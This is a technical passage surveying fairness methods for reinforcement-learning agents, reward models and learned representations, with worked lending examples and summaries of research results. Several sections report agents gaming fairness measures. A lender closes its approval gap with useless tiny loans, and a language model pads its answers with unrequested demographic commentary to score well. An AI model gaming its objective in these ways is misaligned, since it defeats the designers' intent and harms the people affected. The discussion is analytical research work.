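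Suppose that a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms the borrower by 1. The perfect lender's decisions give group A = 1 a benefit of 60 and group A = 0 a benefit of 40. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, welfare is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46. Refusing 20 repayers from group A = 1 leaves both groups with 40, and welfare falls to 40. Approving 20 defaulters from group A = 0 leaves that group with 20, and welfare falls to 32. Both remedies are harmful by this measure, although the gap penalty treated them as equally good.

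Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion with a different welfare function. Maximising it sometimes justifies demographic parity or equalized odds, but often requires departing from them. The difficulty is that someone has to put numbers on the benefits. If a default did the borrower no harm, for example, approving 20 more people from group A = 0 might count as an improvement.

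### Adding welfare scores when the agent runs

All these methods require the designer to know the fairness goal before training. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) change the behaviour of a trained agent without altering its policy's parameters. They assume that the agent's reward was a sum of separate parts, such as benefits to different groups, and that these parts are still observable.

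The welfare-maximising action depends on what each party has received so far. Suppose the running totals are 10 and 2, and the agent can add 1 to either. Adding it to the smaller total gives a welfare of 3w₁ + 10w₂, and adding it to the larger gives 2w₁ + 11w₂. The first is better because w₁ exceeds w₂. If the totals were 2 and 10, the agent should add the 1 to the first party's total instead of the second's, even if nothing else were different.

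Siddique and colleagues therefore train a second network, called QFair, on records of the original agent's behaviour with some random actions mixed in. For each possible action, QFair takes the current state and the running totals R and estimates how much welfare will follow. The adjusted policy is

π′(a | s, R) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Q(s, R, a)/β)

where π is the original policy, Q is the welfare estimate and ∝ means "in proportion to". Actions with high welfare scores become more likely, but the original policy still matters. A smaller β gives fairness more influence. (This β has nothing to do with the weight in Fair-PPO.)

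Siddique and colleagues want to maximise the welfare of the average outcomes, but the gains that QFair learns to predict add up to the average welfare of single runs. The two are the same only when the parties finish in the same order every time. For example, a policy might toss a coin to decide which of two groups gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each group gets 5 on average, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the welfare of the averages is 5, but the welfare of any single run is 3.

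Their experiments concern fairness between objectives and do not involve protected groups. In one, an agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. Its original reward is the sum of the two populations, which tends to favour the stronger species. Over 20 random seeds, the adjusted agents produced the most balanced populations of any method, including agents trained for welfare from the start, and their total populations remained competitive.

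The results were weaker in a simulation with four crops. Plain PPO earned 700 in total, almost all of it from one crop. The adjusted version earned 804, but 724 of that came from one crop and only 0.03 from the least harvested crop. An agent trained on the welfare function from the start earned only 483 in total, but 52 of that came from its least harvested crop. The adjustment can only reweight what the original policy already does, so it can do little for a crop that policy almost never visits. The rise in the total suggests that the original agent had not learned its task very well.

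### Fair reward models for language models

For language models, the reward is usually learned. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its original behavior. If the comparisons contain prejudice, the reward model can pass it on to the language model.

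Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put constraints on the reward model. Their method, FARO, minimises

prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness constraint

with a λ that adapts during training. The model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one response. FARO's version of demographic parity requires the average probability given to the response people actually preferred to be the same in every group. A second version is based on equalized odds. Choi and colleagues call a third "counterfactual fairness", but it compares groups only among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age, and involves no causal model.

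On census data about employment, the parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some of these questions can't be answered from the text, and the correct response is to say so. For the small model Gemma-2-2b, the parity constraint reduced the bias score on such questions from 14.73 to 6.81, and accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. The equalized-odds version reduced bias only to 12.96. These results are compared with the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on human preferences.

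Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on a FARO reward will be at most slightly less fair than one trained on the unconstrained reward. This guarantee only compares the two models with each other, so both could still become less fair than the model they started from.

A hybrid approach makes the reward invariant to group information and then trains the agent on it as usual. Other hybrids also change the observations. *Idea*, a proposal to treat fairness constraints as reliability guarantees for reward models, minimises the mutual information between scores and sensitive categories. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, and it is zero when the score and the category are independent.

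In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They fine-tuned a language model on conversations that made no reference to people, then trained it on prompts that differed only in race or gender. Ordinary training made its responses more helpful but increased the differences between groups.

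Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and altered how training used its scores. Their most successful method takes the responses to the prompt about a man, rewrites them to refer to a woman, and scores them under the prompt about a woman alongside the original responses to that prompt. It then does the reverse, and penalises differences in average score. This slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. A simpler method averaged each response's scores under both prompts, and the model began adding paragraphs of unrequested commentary on demographics. They suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case a reward that treats the groups equally can still encourage it.

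### What a fairness reward can do, and how it fails

An agent with a fairness reward can use the protected attribute to help people. In the simulated hospital, the agent must be able to identify patients with impaired mobility to send them escorts. With a welfare weight of 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the better-off group, an agent will accept a loss of 2 units of benefit for the better-off group to gain 1 for the worse-off group. This is a deliberate attempt to repair a disadvantage, and an agent could not make it without distinguishing the groups.

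The reward can also cover results that take years to appear. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a system that maximises user engagement may serve the majority best and so attract more majority users, which strengthens its incentive to favour them. A penalty on the long-run gap gives the agent an incentive to break this cycle. The penalty also makes the trade-off explicit, because a regulator who sees λ = 110 knows the lender will give up at most 1.10 in profit to remove a point of disparity.

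All of this depends on choosing the right measure. In 2022 Meta settled allegations by the US Department of Justice about discriminatory advertising, and changed how it delivers housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the settlement's metric counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it, so ten views by one person count as much as one view each by ten people. The settlement also allows Meta to reduce disparities by showing the advertisements to fewer people. In tests with real advertisements, Meta's system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought less exposure. The evaluation also tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at lower cost.

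Fairness is also difficult to measure in reward models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness as equal average scores across groups, where each group has its own prompts. But as Demir and colleagues explain, standard training determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts need not share a scale, so a gap between the groups' averages may not reflect any difference in the quality of the responses.

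Even an accurate measure can be easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If the agent can choose the size of each loan, and a default on a tiny loan loses only 0.01, it can close the gap in approval rates by approving tiny loans to 20 people in group A = 0 who will default, losing 0.2 in total instead of 20. A λ of 2 is enough to make this worthwhile. The approval rates are then equal, but the new borrowers have loans too small to use and defaults on their records.

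## Why put fairness outside the reward

The lender that closed its approval gap with tiny loans was maximising its reward correctly. Its designer had chosen a poor measure of fairness and could look for a better one. Holtman argues that designers can instead leave the goal unchanged and limit what the agent considers when pursuing it.

People already demand this of each other. A business owner who must treat men and women alike may know which sex is more profitable, but must not act on it. Civil servants likewise have to ignore certain facts about the citizens they deal with. Holtman has no doubt that people can do this, since even small children can agree that the floor is lava and act accordingly. Society tends to make such demands most strictly of powerful actors such as governments, and Holtman would extend them to powerful AI systems.

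### Fines as a cost of doing business

In Holtman's customer-service example, the agent learns which customers complain to the regulator and gives the expensive service only to them. The regulator meant the fine to tell the company to stop mistreating customers. The agent only weighs the fine against profit, as the lender does with a fairness penalty, and keeps mistreating any customer for whom the expected fine is lower than the cost of good service.

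People may disagree about whether this is wrong. Holtman imagines one person who objects to it in principle, and another who accepts it as long as even the worst-treated customers get service within the range of normal business practice. The larger worry is that if every company and customer could cheaply run such an agent, companies would have to game the rules to stay in business, customers would game the companies in return, and whole markets could become unstable. Writing in 2021, Holtman thought this scenario would require at least one more major technical breakthrough.

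A bigger fine only raises how much an agent must gain from an unfair decision for it to be worthwhile. Removing the regulator from the agent's world model takes away both the ability and the incentive to weigh the fine against that gain.

Hiding data achieves only part of this. If the company only deleted past complaints from the agent's inputs, the agent could still save money by predicting who would complain, and it might learn to do so from the way customers write. If there is no regulator in the model, the agent gains nothing from predicting correctly.

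### Editing a learned model

In Holtman's design, the agent first learns an accurate world model. A separate program then edits that model, for example by erasing the difference between male and female customers. The agent chooses actions by scoring them with the edited model, which is intentionally wrong in one specific way.

A regulator could require this step and audit it. The edit would probably be imperfect, since a regulator affects a business in ways other than fines, and the model might still capture some of them. Holtman does not think this matters much, because markets can tolerate some gaming.

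Making the edit is the harder problem. A deep neural network stores a fact such as "the floor is made of wood" across a huge set of numbers that nobody can read, and in 2021 no software could reliably change that fact to "the floor is made of lava". Holtman describes some ways around this. A designer can build the model by hand, using older AI techniques. The agent can learn a causal model, which a program can edit to satisfy counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues showed. Or the designer can leave the unreadable model as it is and wrap it in a causal graph that produces the desired wrong predictions.

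Holtman accepts the resulting loss of reward as the cost of a better participant in society.

### Can learning undo the edit?

When Holtman presented the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that the learned model would compensate for the edit. If the edit is inside a system that learns to maximise reward, and it lowers that reward, the system should learn to cancel it.

Suppose an accurate model gives applicants from group A = 1 an extra 4 points on their repayment score, and the edit halves this to 2. If training adjusts the learned model to maximise profit from the final decisions, it can raise the extra points to 8. The edit then halves these to 4, which restores the full difference between the groups.

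Holtman replied that this requires two unlikely conditions. The first is an edit that a distorted model can cancel. Setting the group's extra score to zero prevents this, because the result is the same whether the learned value was 4 or 8. An editing program could also prevent it by adjusting the model until it meets some fairness criterion. The second condition is a feedback loop that pushes the learned model towards the exact distortion that cancels the edit. When training fits the model to past observations, as it normally does, it will correct a value of 8 because 4 predicts repayment better.

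The second condition is easiest to rule out in an agent that learns a separate predictive model. An agent that learns directly which actions bring reward mixes prediction and decision, so the designer has to take more care. Holtman also offered no assurance against an attacker who manipulates the agent's environment.

The commenter conceded that if the learning step is properly insulated from the edit, the learned model has no incentive to compensate, and that a designer who found the part of the model that detects a customer's gender could legitimately fix it at a middle value. But the commenter doubted that such a part always exists, because a model learned from scratch may spread its knowledge of gender across many components, making it hard to remove. Evidence that an edit worked would then have to come from testing the system's behaviour, which many regulators and businesses are wary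 of relying on.

This doubt seems more serious than the original objection, because an edit can fail even if nothing compensates for it. If the lender's model also uses postcodes, setting the group's extra score to zero does not remove any information the postcodes carry about group membership.

### When the reward pays for unfairness

An agent can maximise some rewards only by treating people differently according to a protected attribute. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for identifying such rewards. The method starts with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also marks the agent's decision and its reward. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes.

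A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some other value would change the decision in at least one possible case:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), for some value x and some ε

Here ε stands for all the unobserved individual parts, D is the actual decision, and D_x is the decision after setting X to x and recomputing everything that X affects. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

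Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, had stated the equivalent theorem that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when the attribute has no response incentive.

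A policy that responds to a person's group is counterfactually unfair, because it would decide differently about that person if the group were different. When there is a response incentive, all optimal policies are unfair in this way, so no amount of extra training or data can produce an agent that is both optimal and counterfactually fair. When there is none, at least one fair policy earns as much reward as any other, but the agent might still learn an unfair policy that earns the same.

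In the lending example, suppose a loan is profitable exactly when the applicant earns at least 45. The optimal policy is then the cut-off at 45, which is counterfactually unfair. Group membership therefore has a response incentive, even though it is not a term in the reward. The averaging rule is counterfactually fair but loses money, because it accepts people in group A = 0 who earn between 40 and 45 and refuses people in group A = 1 who earn between 45 and 50.

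Deleting the group from the lender's world model changes nothing here, because the cut-off never used it. To make the agent counterfactually fair, Holtman's edit would have to make repayment in the model depend on U, the part of income that does not come from the group. An agent maximising profit in that model would treat the applicant and the counterfactual twin alike. Like the averaging rule, the agent would have to know each applicant's group.

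### Reading incentives from a diagram

A designer can check for response incentives before choosing any numbers:

1. For each observation, ask whether it could tell the agent anything useful about its reward that the other observations do not. If it could not, delete its arrow into the decision.
2. Look for a path that follows the arrows from the protected attribute to the decision. If no path remains, there is no response incentive. If one does, at least some sets of numbers that fit the diagram will produce one.

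Everitt and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades. Gender affects none of these. The first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, because gender doesn't help predict grades. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the predictor can have an incentive to be unfair with respect to race but not gender. A poorly trained predictor could still be unfair with respect to gender, because gender is one of its inputs.

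The university can remove the incentive by withholding each applicant's high school from the predictor. But race then helps to predict grades, which it didn't do when the predictor knew the school, so the predictor will use any unexpected correlation that reveals race.

The test requires the designer to know what causes what, and it cannot measure how strong an incentive is. It can also raise false alarms. The lender whose edited model depends on U does not respond to group membership, but the test still flags it because the diagram has a path from group to decision and the test cannot detect that the two effects cancel. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that this line of work had covered only one agent making one decision, although choosing a whole policy in advance can count as a single decision. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) observes that the analysis is purely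 descriptive, since it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do, given the causal graph. Carey and colleagues see a great practical advantage in the test because it lets a designer judge a whole method of training instead of checking each trained model.

The choice of reward can even create a large disparity where the data contain almost none. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a test. 80% of men and 20% of women have maths degrees, and everyone else has a statistics degree. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the model is rewarded with one point for each correct pass-or-fail prediction, it does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician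 will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points. If the designer instead penalises the squared error of a predicted probability, the best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between the average predictions for men and women stays at 1.2 points.

Squared error does not always prevent this, because a model without access to gender may be unable to separate what its inputs reveal about gender from what they reveal about the outcome. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the protected attribute as an input always removes the incentive to widen the gap under such a reward. The optimal prediction is then the average outcome for people with the same inputs and gender, so the predictions for each gender average to that gender's true rate. But the model may give different predictions for two people who differ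 only in gender, and so fail the flip test.

### Two universities with the same input

An agent can have the same response incentive whether its reason for using an input is acceptable or not. In the Berkeley admissions case, gender affected admission through applicants' choice of department. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical universities that both use an applicant's choice of department and both want students who will perform well. The first also wants the right number of students in each department. The second secretly wants to change the balance between men and women, and uses department as a proxy for gender.

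The causal path from gender to admission is the same at both universities. They differ in whether the university could do better if it learned the applicant's gender before deciding. If it could, it has what Everitt and colleagues call an observation incentive for gender. The first university has none, because once it knows the department, gender has no bearing on its goals. The second may have one, which suggests that it uses department to infer gender.

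An outsider may be unable to apply this test, because the second university is unlikely to announce its aim. The designer of a trained system is in a better position to apply it, because they chose both the reward and the inputs.

Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that a system has an unfair incentive only if the attribute has both a response incentive and an observation incentive. Their own example suggests this is too lenient. An agent predicts car accidents from people's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded, but not how many happen. The agent has a response incentive for race, because addresses help it predict the records. It has no observation incentive for race, because race adds no useful information once the agent has the address. The agent therefore passes the combined test, even though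 it will rate drivers of one race as more dangerous because of how accidents in their neighbourhoods are recorded.

### Agents that chose partners by colour

These theorems describe optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested what reinforcement learners do when a visible group marker happens to predict who makes a good partner. Statistical discrimination means judging people by an easily visible trait that correlates with what the decision-maker wants to know, and it requires no dislike of either group.

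In their simulation, six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples on the other side. A boat moves quickly if both rowers paddle. If one flails instead, the boat slows and a partner who is paddling loses some reward. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it throughout an episode, so an agent can in principle remember who paddled.

Each learner trained with players drawn from a community of 20 programmed rowers. Ten of these were purple and ten teal, and ten paddled while ten flailed. Only the overlap varied. At one extreme every purple player paddled, at the other every teal player did, and in the balanced community colour predicted nothing. The researchers then placed the trained agents in new communities where colour and behaviour were unrelated, and counted their partners over 50 episodes. Their discrimination index is

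|P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

where P_pc is the number of trips with purple cooperators (paddlers), P_td the number with teal defectors (flailers), and so on. An agent that made 25 trips with purple paddlers, 25 with purple flailers and none with teal players would score 50. One that split its 50 trips equally between purple and teal paddlers would score −50.

The index rose roughly in proportion to the bias of the training community. Agents from highly biased communities always discriminated by colour, some almost as much as the environment allowed. Memory helped a little. In episodes with eight races, the average index of agents without memory rose from 8.7 in the first race to 13.2 in the last, while that of agents with memory fell from 6.8 to 4.6. But even agents with memory did not reliably seek out the paddlers, although they could see who was paddling.

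Colour was not part of the reward, so the agents learned to discriminate because doing so earned them more reward during training. They continued to discriminate in the test communities, where it no longer had this benefit. Removing an incentive when an agent goes into use may therefore be too late. The evidence comes from one simple game, with only one learner of each colour for each combination of community, agent type and number of races. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not try to build agents that ignore colour, partly because this would typically require the designer to know how colour, behaviour and reward are causally related.

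### When swapping people should swap the decisions

In a team, fairness cannot always mean that the decision stays the same, because different members need to do different things. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, used a related property called equivariance. Let s be the state of the world, π(s) the list of actions that the team takes, and σ an operation that swaps team members. Then

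Invariance: π(σ·s) = π(s)

Equivariance: π(σ·s) = σ·π(s)

When two inputs are swapped, an invariant function gives the same output, while an equivariant function swaps its outputs to match. Suppose a lender considers two applications at once, approving the first and refusing the second. If someone swaps the files, an equivariant lender refuses the first and approves the second, so each person gets the same decision as before. An invariant lender would still approve whichever file came first. Equivariance over the whole list therefore makes each person's decision invariant to their place in it.

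Grupen and colleagues trained three pursuers to catch an evader, with a shared reward for any capture. The pursuers learned to divide the work unequally, with two herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The protected attribute here is a pursuer's identity. The team counts as fair if the mutual information between the pursuers' identities and their individual contributions to the reward is zero.

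Their first method, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same policy, with identical parameters. If two pursuers trade places, they also trade actions, and everything that follows is the same with their roles reversed. Since each starting position is as likely as its swapped version, every pursuer makes the same share of captures on average. The proof assumes that the pursuers are identical in every way that affects performance, such as speed. The guarantee fails without that assumption. A slower pursuer, for example, would probably make fewer captures even with a shared policy.

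Fair-E spread the captures much more evenly. But when the pursuers moved at less than about 0.9 times the evader's speed, Fair-E's capture rate fell much faster than the unconstrained team's. Slow pursuers have to specialise to succeed, and Fair-E prevents that.

The second method, Fair-ER, lets the policies differ but penalises the difference. Each action is a direction of movement, so the penalty for two pursuers is

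1 − cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions that their policies would choose in the same state. It is 0 if the directions agree and 2 if they are opposite. A weight λ sets how much this matters. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team kept up its capture rate until its speed fell to about 0.7, in exchange for a small loss of fairness. With λ = 1 it did worse than Fair-E.

Fairness therefore reduced performance only a little when the task was easy but a great deal when it was hard. The fairness measure needs care because very slow teams also scored well on it. When no pursuer catches anything, they all do equally badly, and the measure counts that as fair. Fair-ER also shows that a designer can encourage invariance through the training objective, but its penalty differs from the lender's because it compares what the policies would do rather than how well each pursuer fares.

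### Comparing the two approaches

| | Fairness in the reward | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | An optimal agent gives up reward for fairer results, up to a price or limit | The decision does not change with the attribute, in the sense the designer chose |
| What the designer needs | A measure of unfair results, a weight or limit, and people's groups for the measurement | A list of attributes, a choice of what stays fixed, and often a causal model |
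| How it fails | The agent pays the penalty, or satisfies the measure in a useless way | Proxies get through, or the designer fixed the wrong things |

The guarantees differ most when the stakes change. In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 110 made the lender close its approval gap, but it was no longer enough once the loans doubled in size. An agent that truly cannot distinguish the groups does not trade fairness against reward, so larger loans give it no reason to start discriminating. This is the strongest argument for putting fairness outside the reward, but it applies only while the invariance holds. If the agent merely lacks the protected attribute as an input, larger loans also give it more reason to infer that attribute.

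Failures of invariance can also be harder to notice. A designer who rewards equal approval rates already measures them and will see if a gap remains, but one who has removed the protected attribute may not be measuring anything by group, and may not even have recorded the groups. Checking for proxies requires group data, even if the agent never receives it.

The two approaches also treat existing inequality differently. With the cut-off at 45, the lender approves 20 of the 100 applicants in group A = 0 and 40 of the 100 in group A = 1. Suppose it could pay 30 for a training course that raises every income in group A = 0 by 10. Another 20 people would then qualify, and their loans would bring in a profit of 20. The course would lose 10 overall, so an agent that maximizes only profit would not buy it. With a penalty weight of 110, closing the 20-point gap in approval rates would also remove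 a penalty of 22, so buying the course would raise the agent's reward by 12.

An invariant agent has no reason to pay for the course, because its reward still counts only profit and its world model contains no gap between the groups. The averaging rule would equalise approvals at 30 from each group, but members of group A = 0 would still earn 10 less. The agent could not offer the course specifically to group A = 0, because that decision would depend on the protected attribute. A designer who wants to close the income gap has to give the job to a person or system allowed to consider group membership.

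## Removing the attribute from learned representations, and what it costs

The lender in the running example uses a few numbers, and its designer can write an equation for the number that differs between groups. Many agents instead act on images, text or long records, which a neural network first turns into a representation. If a person's group cannot be inferred from the representation, nobody who relies on it alone can favour a group, whether by accident or on purpose. Zemel and colleagues tried to build such representations in 2013, and many methods have followed.

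Researchers usually judge these methods by decodability, which is how well a classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation, called a probe, can do so.

### Deleting the column is not enough

A designer can delete the box for an applicant's group from a loan form, but an X-ray has no such box to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on data from hospitals they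 had not trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the information but could not find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still worked after the researchers removed information about bone density, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, they did better than chance. Cropping or blurring the images therefore would not solve the designer's problem.

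*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart, which revealed less. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over reliably to new institutions. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, through other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

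Both experiments show that a diagnostic model could use race, but not that one does. This is worrying because doctors often cannot see race in the images, so they might not notice if a model used it.

### An encoder and an adversary

If a designer cannot delete the attribute, they can train a network to remove it. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) did this by making two parts of a system compete. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed the idea into a method called LAFTR. An encoder turns each input into a representation Z, a classifier predicts the outcome from Z, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from Z. An optional decoder reconstructs the original input from Z and the attribute, which encourages Z to keep other information that might be useful later. The system's objective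 is

L = αL_class + βL_rebuild + γL_adv

L_class is the classifier's error, L_rebuild is the decoder's error, and L_adv measures the adversary's success. The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the encoder, classifier and decoder to make L smaller.
2. Hold those three fixed, and adjust the adversary to make L larger.

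For demographic parity, L_adv is the share of group A = 1 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group A = 0 that it identifies correctly, minus 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect adversary.

In the lending example, suppose again that U takes every value between −25 and 25 equally often. If Z is the applicant's income, the adversary can guess A = 1 whenever income is at least 35 and A = 0 otherwise. This rule is correct for 60% of each group, so L_adv is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. An encoder that receives the applicant's group can subtract 10 from every income in group A = 1. The adjusted incomes then have the same distribution in both groups, so the adversary can do no better than chance.

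Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the parity gap of any decision rule that uses Z, because an adversary can use the decision as its guess about the group. If a lender approves 56% of group A = 1 and 44% of group A = 0, an adversary can guess A = 1 for everyone the lender approves and A = 0 for everyone else. It is then correct for 56% of each group and scores 0.56 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, which is the parity gap. If the best adversary scores zero, no lender using Z can have a gap. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the encoder has to hide the group among repayers and among defaulters separately.

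Removing the attribute from a representation protects people even from a decision-maker who wants to discriminate. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to buyers with unknown aims, much like Zemel and colleagues' impartial party. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) consider such a division of labour the only advantage unique to fair representations. They think simpler and more transparent methods may be preferable for a single decision-maker.

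The encoder and adversary are difficult to keep in balance during training. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* explains that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal about how to improve, while one that is too poor gives an uninformative signal. One remedy is to stop updating the adversary when its accuracy rises above a threshold such as 90%, and to stop updating the encoder when the adversary's accuracy falls below a threshold such as 60%.

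### Matching the distributions directly

Another approach dispenses with the adversary and penalises the difference between the groups' representations. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = ‖average of ψ(z) in group 0 − average of ψ(z) in group 1‖²

Here ψ(z) is a list of statistics computed from the representation z. If the list contained only z itself, the penalty would compare only the groups' averages, so it would be zero for two distributions with the same average but different spreads. The usual remedy is a kernel, which in effect compares infinitely many statistics. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

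Parikh and colleagues tested how much protection comes from matching averages alone. They used Dutch census data to predict whether people had high-level occupations, and penalised differences between men's and women's average scores among people with the same outcome. A strong penalty reduced these differences to zero, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.055 to about 0.08 because the spread of scores still differed between the groups.

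### How a weak adversary gives false assurance

Both approaches check the representation with a limited set of tests. The theorem applies only to the best possible adversary, and the one a designer trained may have missed information about the protected attribute that remains in the representation.

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) trained representations of census income data with three adversarial methods, with sex as the protected attribute. They then recovered sex from the representations using adversaries outside the family used in training. For LAFTR, they used a larger network, with three layers of 200 neurons instead of one layer of 8. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough.

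| Method | Accuracy on income | Sex recovered by the training family | Sex recovered by a different adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% |

MaxEnt-ARL is the most worrying case. Its designer would have seen an adversary predict sex no better than a coin toss, and might have released a representation from which someone else could recover sex 85% of the time.

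Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, the representation contains exactly as much information about the protected attribute as the input did. Training can make that information harder to find but cannot remove it. Similarly, a lender that divided every income by a million would not remove any information about income, since anyone could multiply the numbers back.

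The theorem doesn't apply to some networks because they lose information. A common type of neuron does this by turning every negative number into zero, and rounding the representation coarsely or adding random noise can do it too. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated searches for the best probe instead of a few hand-picked probes. They fitted about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 searches, and concluded that methods without randomness or rounding have serious trouble removing the attribute.

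A model can have a small fairness gap while its representation still encodes the protected attribute. Parikh and colleagues used adversarial training on a model that predicts edema (excess fluid) from chest X-rays. Its average parity gap was 0.07 and its equalized-odds gap was 0.03, but probes could still predict the patient's sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.95. In a smaller exploratory study, they found that one method reduced linear probes almost to chance, while nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 or more.

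### Flows and statistical guarantees

Balunović and colleagues wanted a limit on what any adversary could do, including ones nobody had thought of. Their encoder is a normalizing flow, a reversible function that lets its user calculate exactly how likely each output is. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate how likely each possible input is in each group.
2. Train two flows, one for each group, to make the groups' representations as similar as possible while keeping them useful for prediction.
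3. For any representation z, run both flows backwards to calculate how likely z is in each group.

The best adversary simply guesses the group in which z is more likely. When the two groups are equally common, its accuracy is

(1 + Δ)/2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the groups' representations, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For raw incomes in the lending example Δ is 0.2, so no adversary can guess the group correctly more than 60% of the time. In the census experiment, the calculated limit was 61.1%, and the adversary that Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6%.

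Flows can hide a person's group, even though a reversible function loses no information, because each group has its own flow. An income of 40 in group A = 0 and an income of 50 in group A = 1 can become the same z, and nobody can recover the income from z without knowing which flow to reverse. The encoder therefore needs to know each person's group, as does the averaging rule for the lender.

For categorical data, the method can minimize Δ by pairing the most common kind of person in one group with the most common kind in the other, then the second most common, and so on. This can severely reduce accuracy if it pairs people who would repay with people who would default. Pairing people only within the same predicted outcome is more accurate but hides the group less well. On a health dataset, flows reduced the parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by 3.9%, but on a crime dataset,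 where outcome and group were closely linked, accuracy fell substantially.

The limit holds for the distributions estimated in the first step, so it will be wrong if those estimates are wrong. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, FRG, that avoids estimating them. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap ε and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. FRG trains a representation and an adversary on most of the data, then runs the adversary on held-out data and uses the results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the worst gap that any use of the representation could produce. If the bound is at most ε, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test more candidates on the same held-out data, because one would eventually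 pass by luck.

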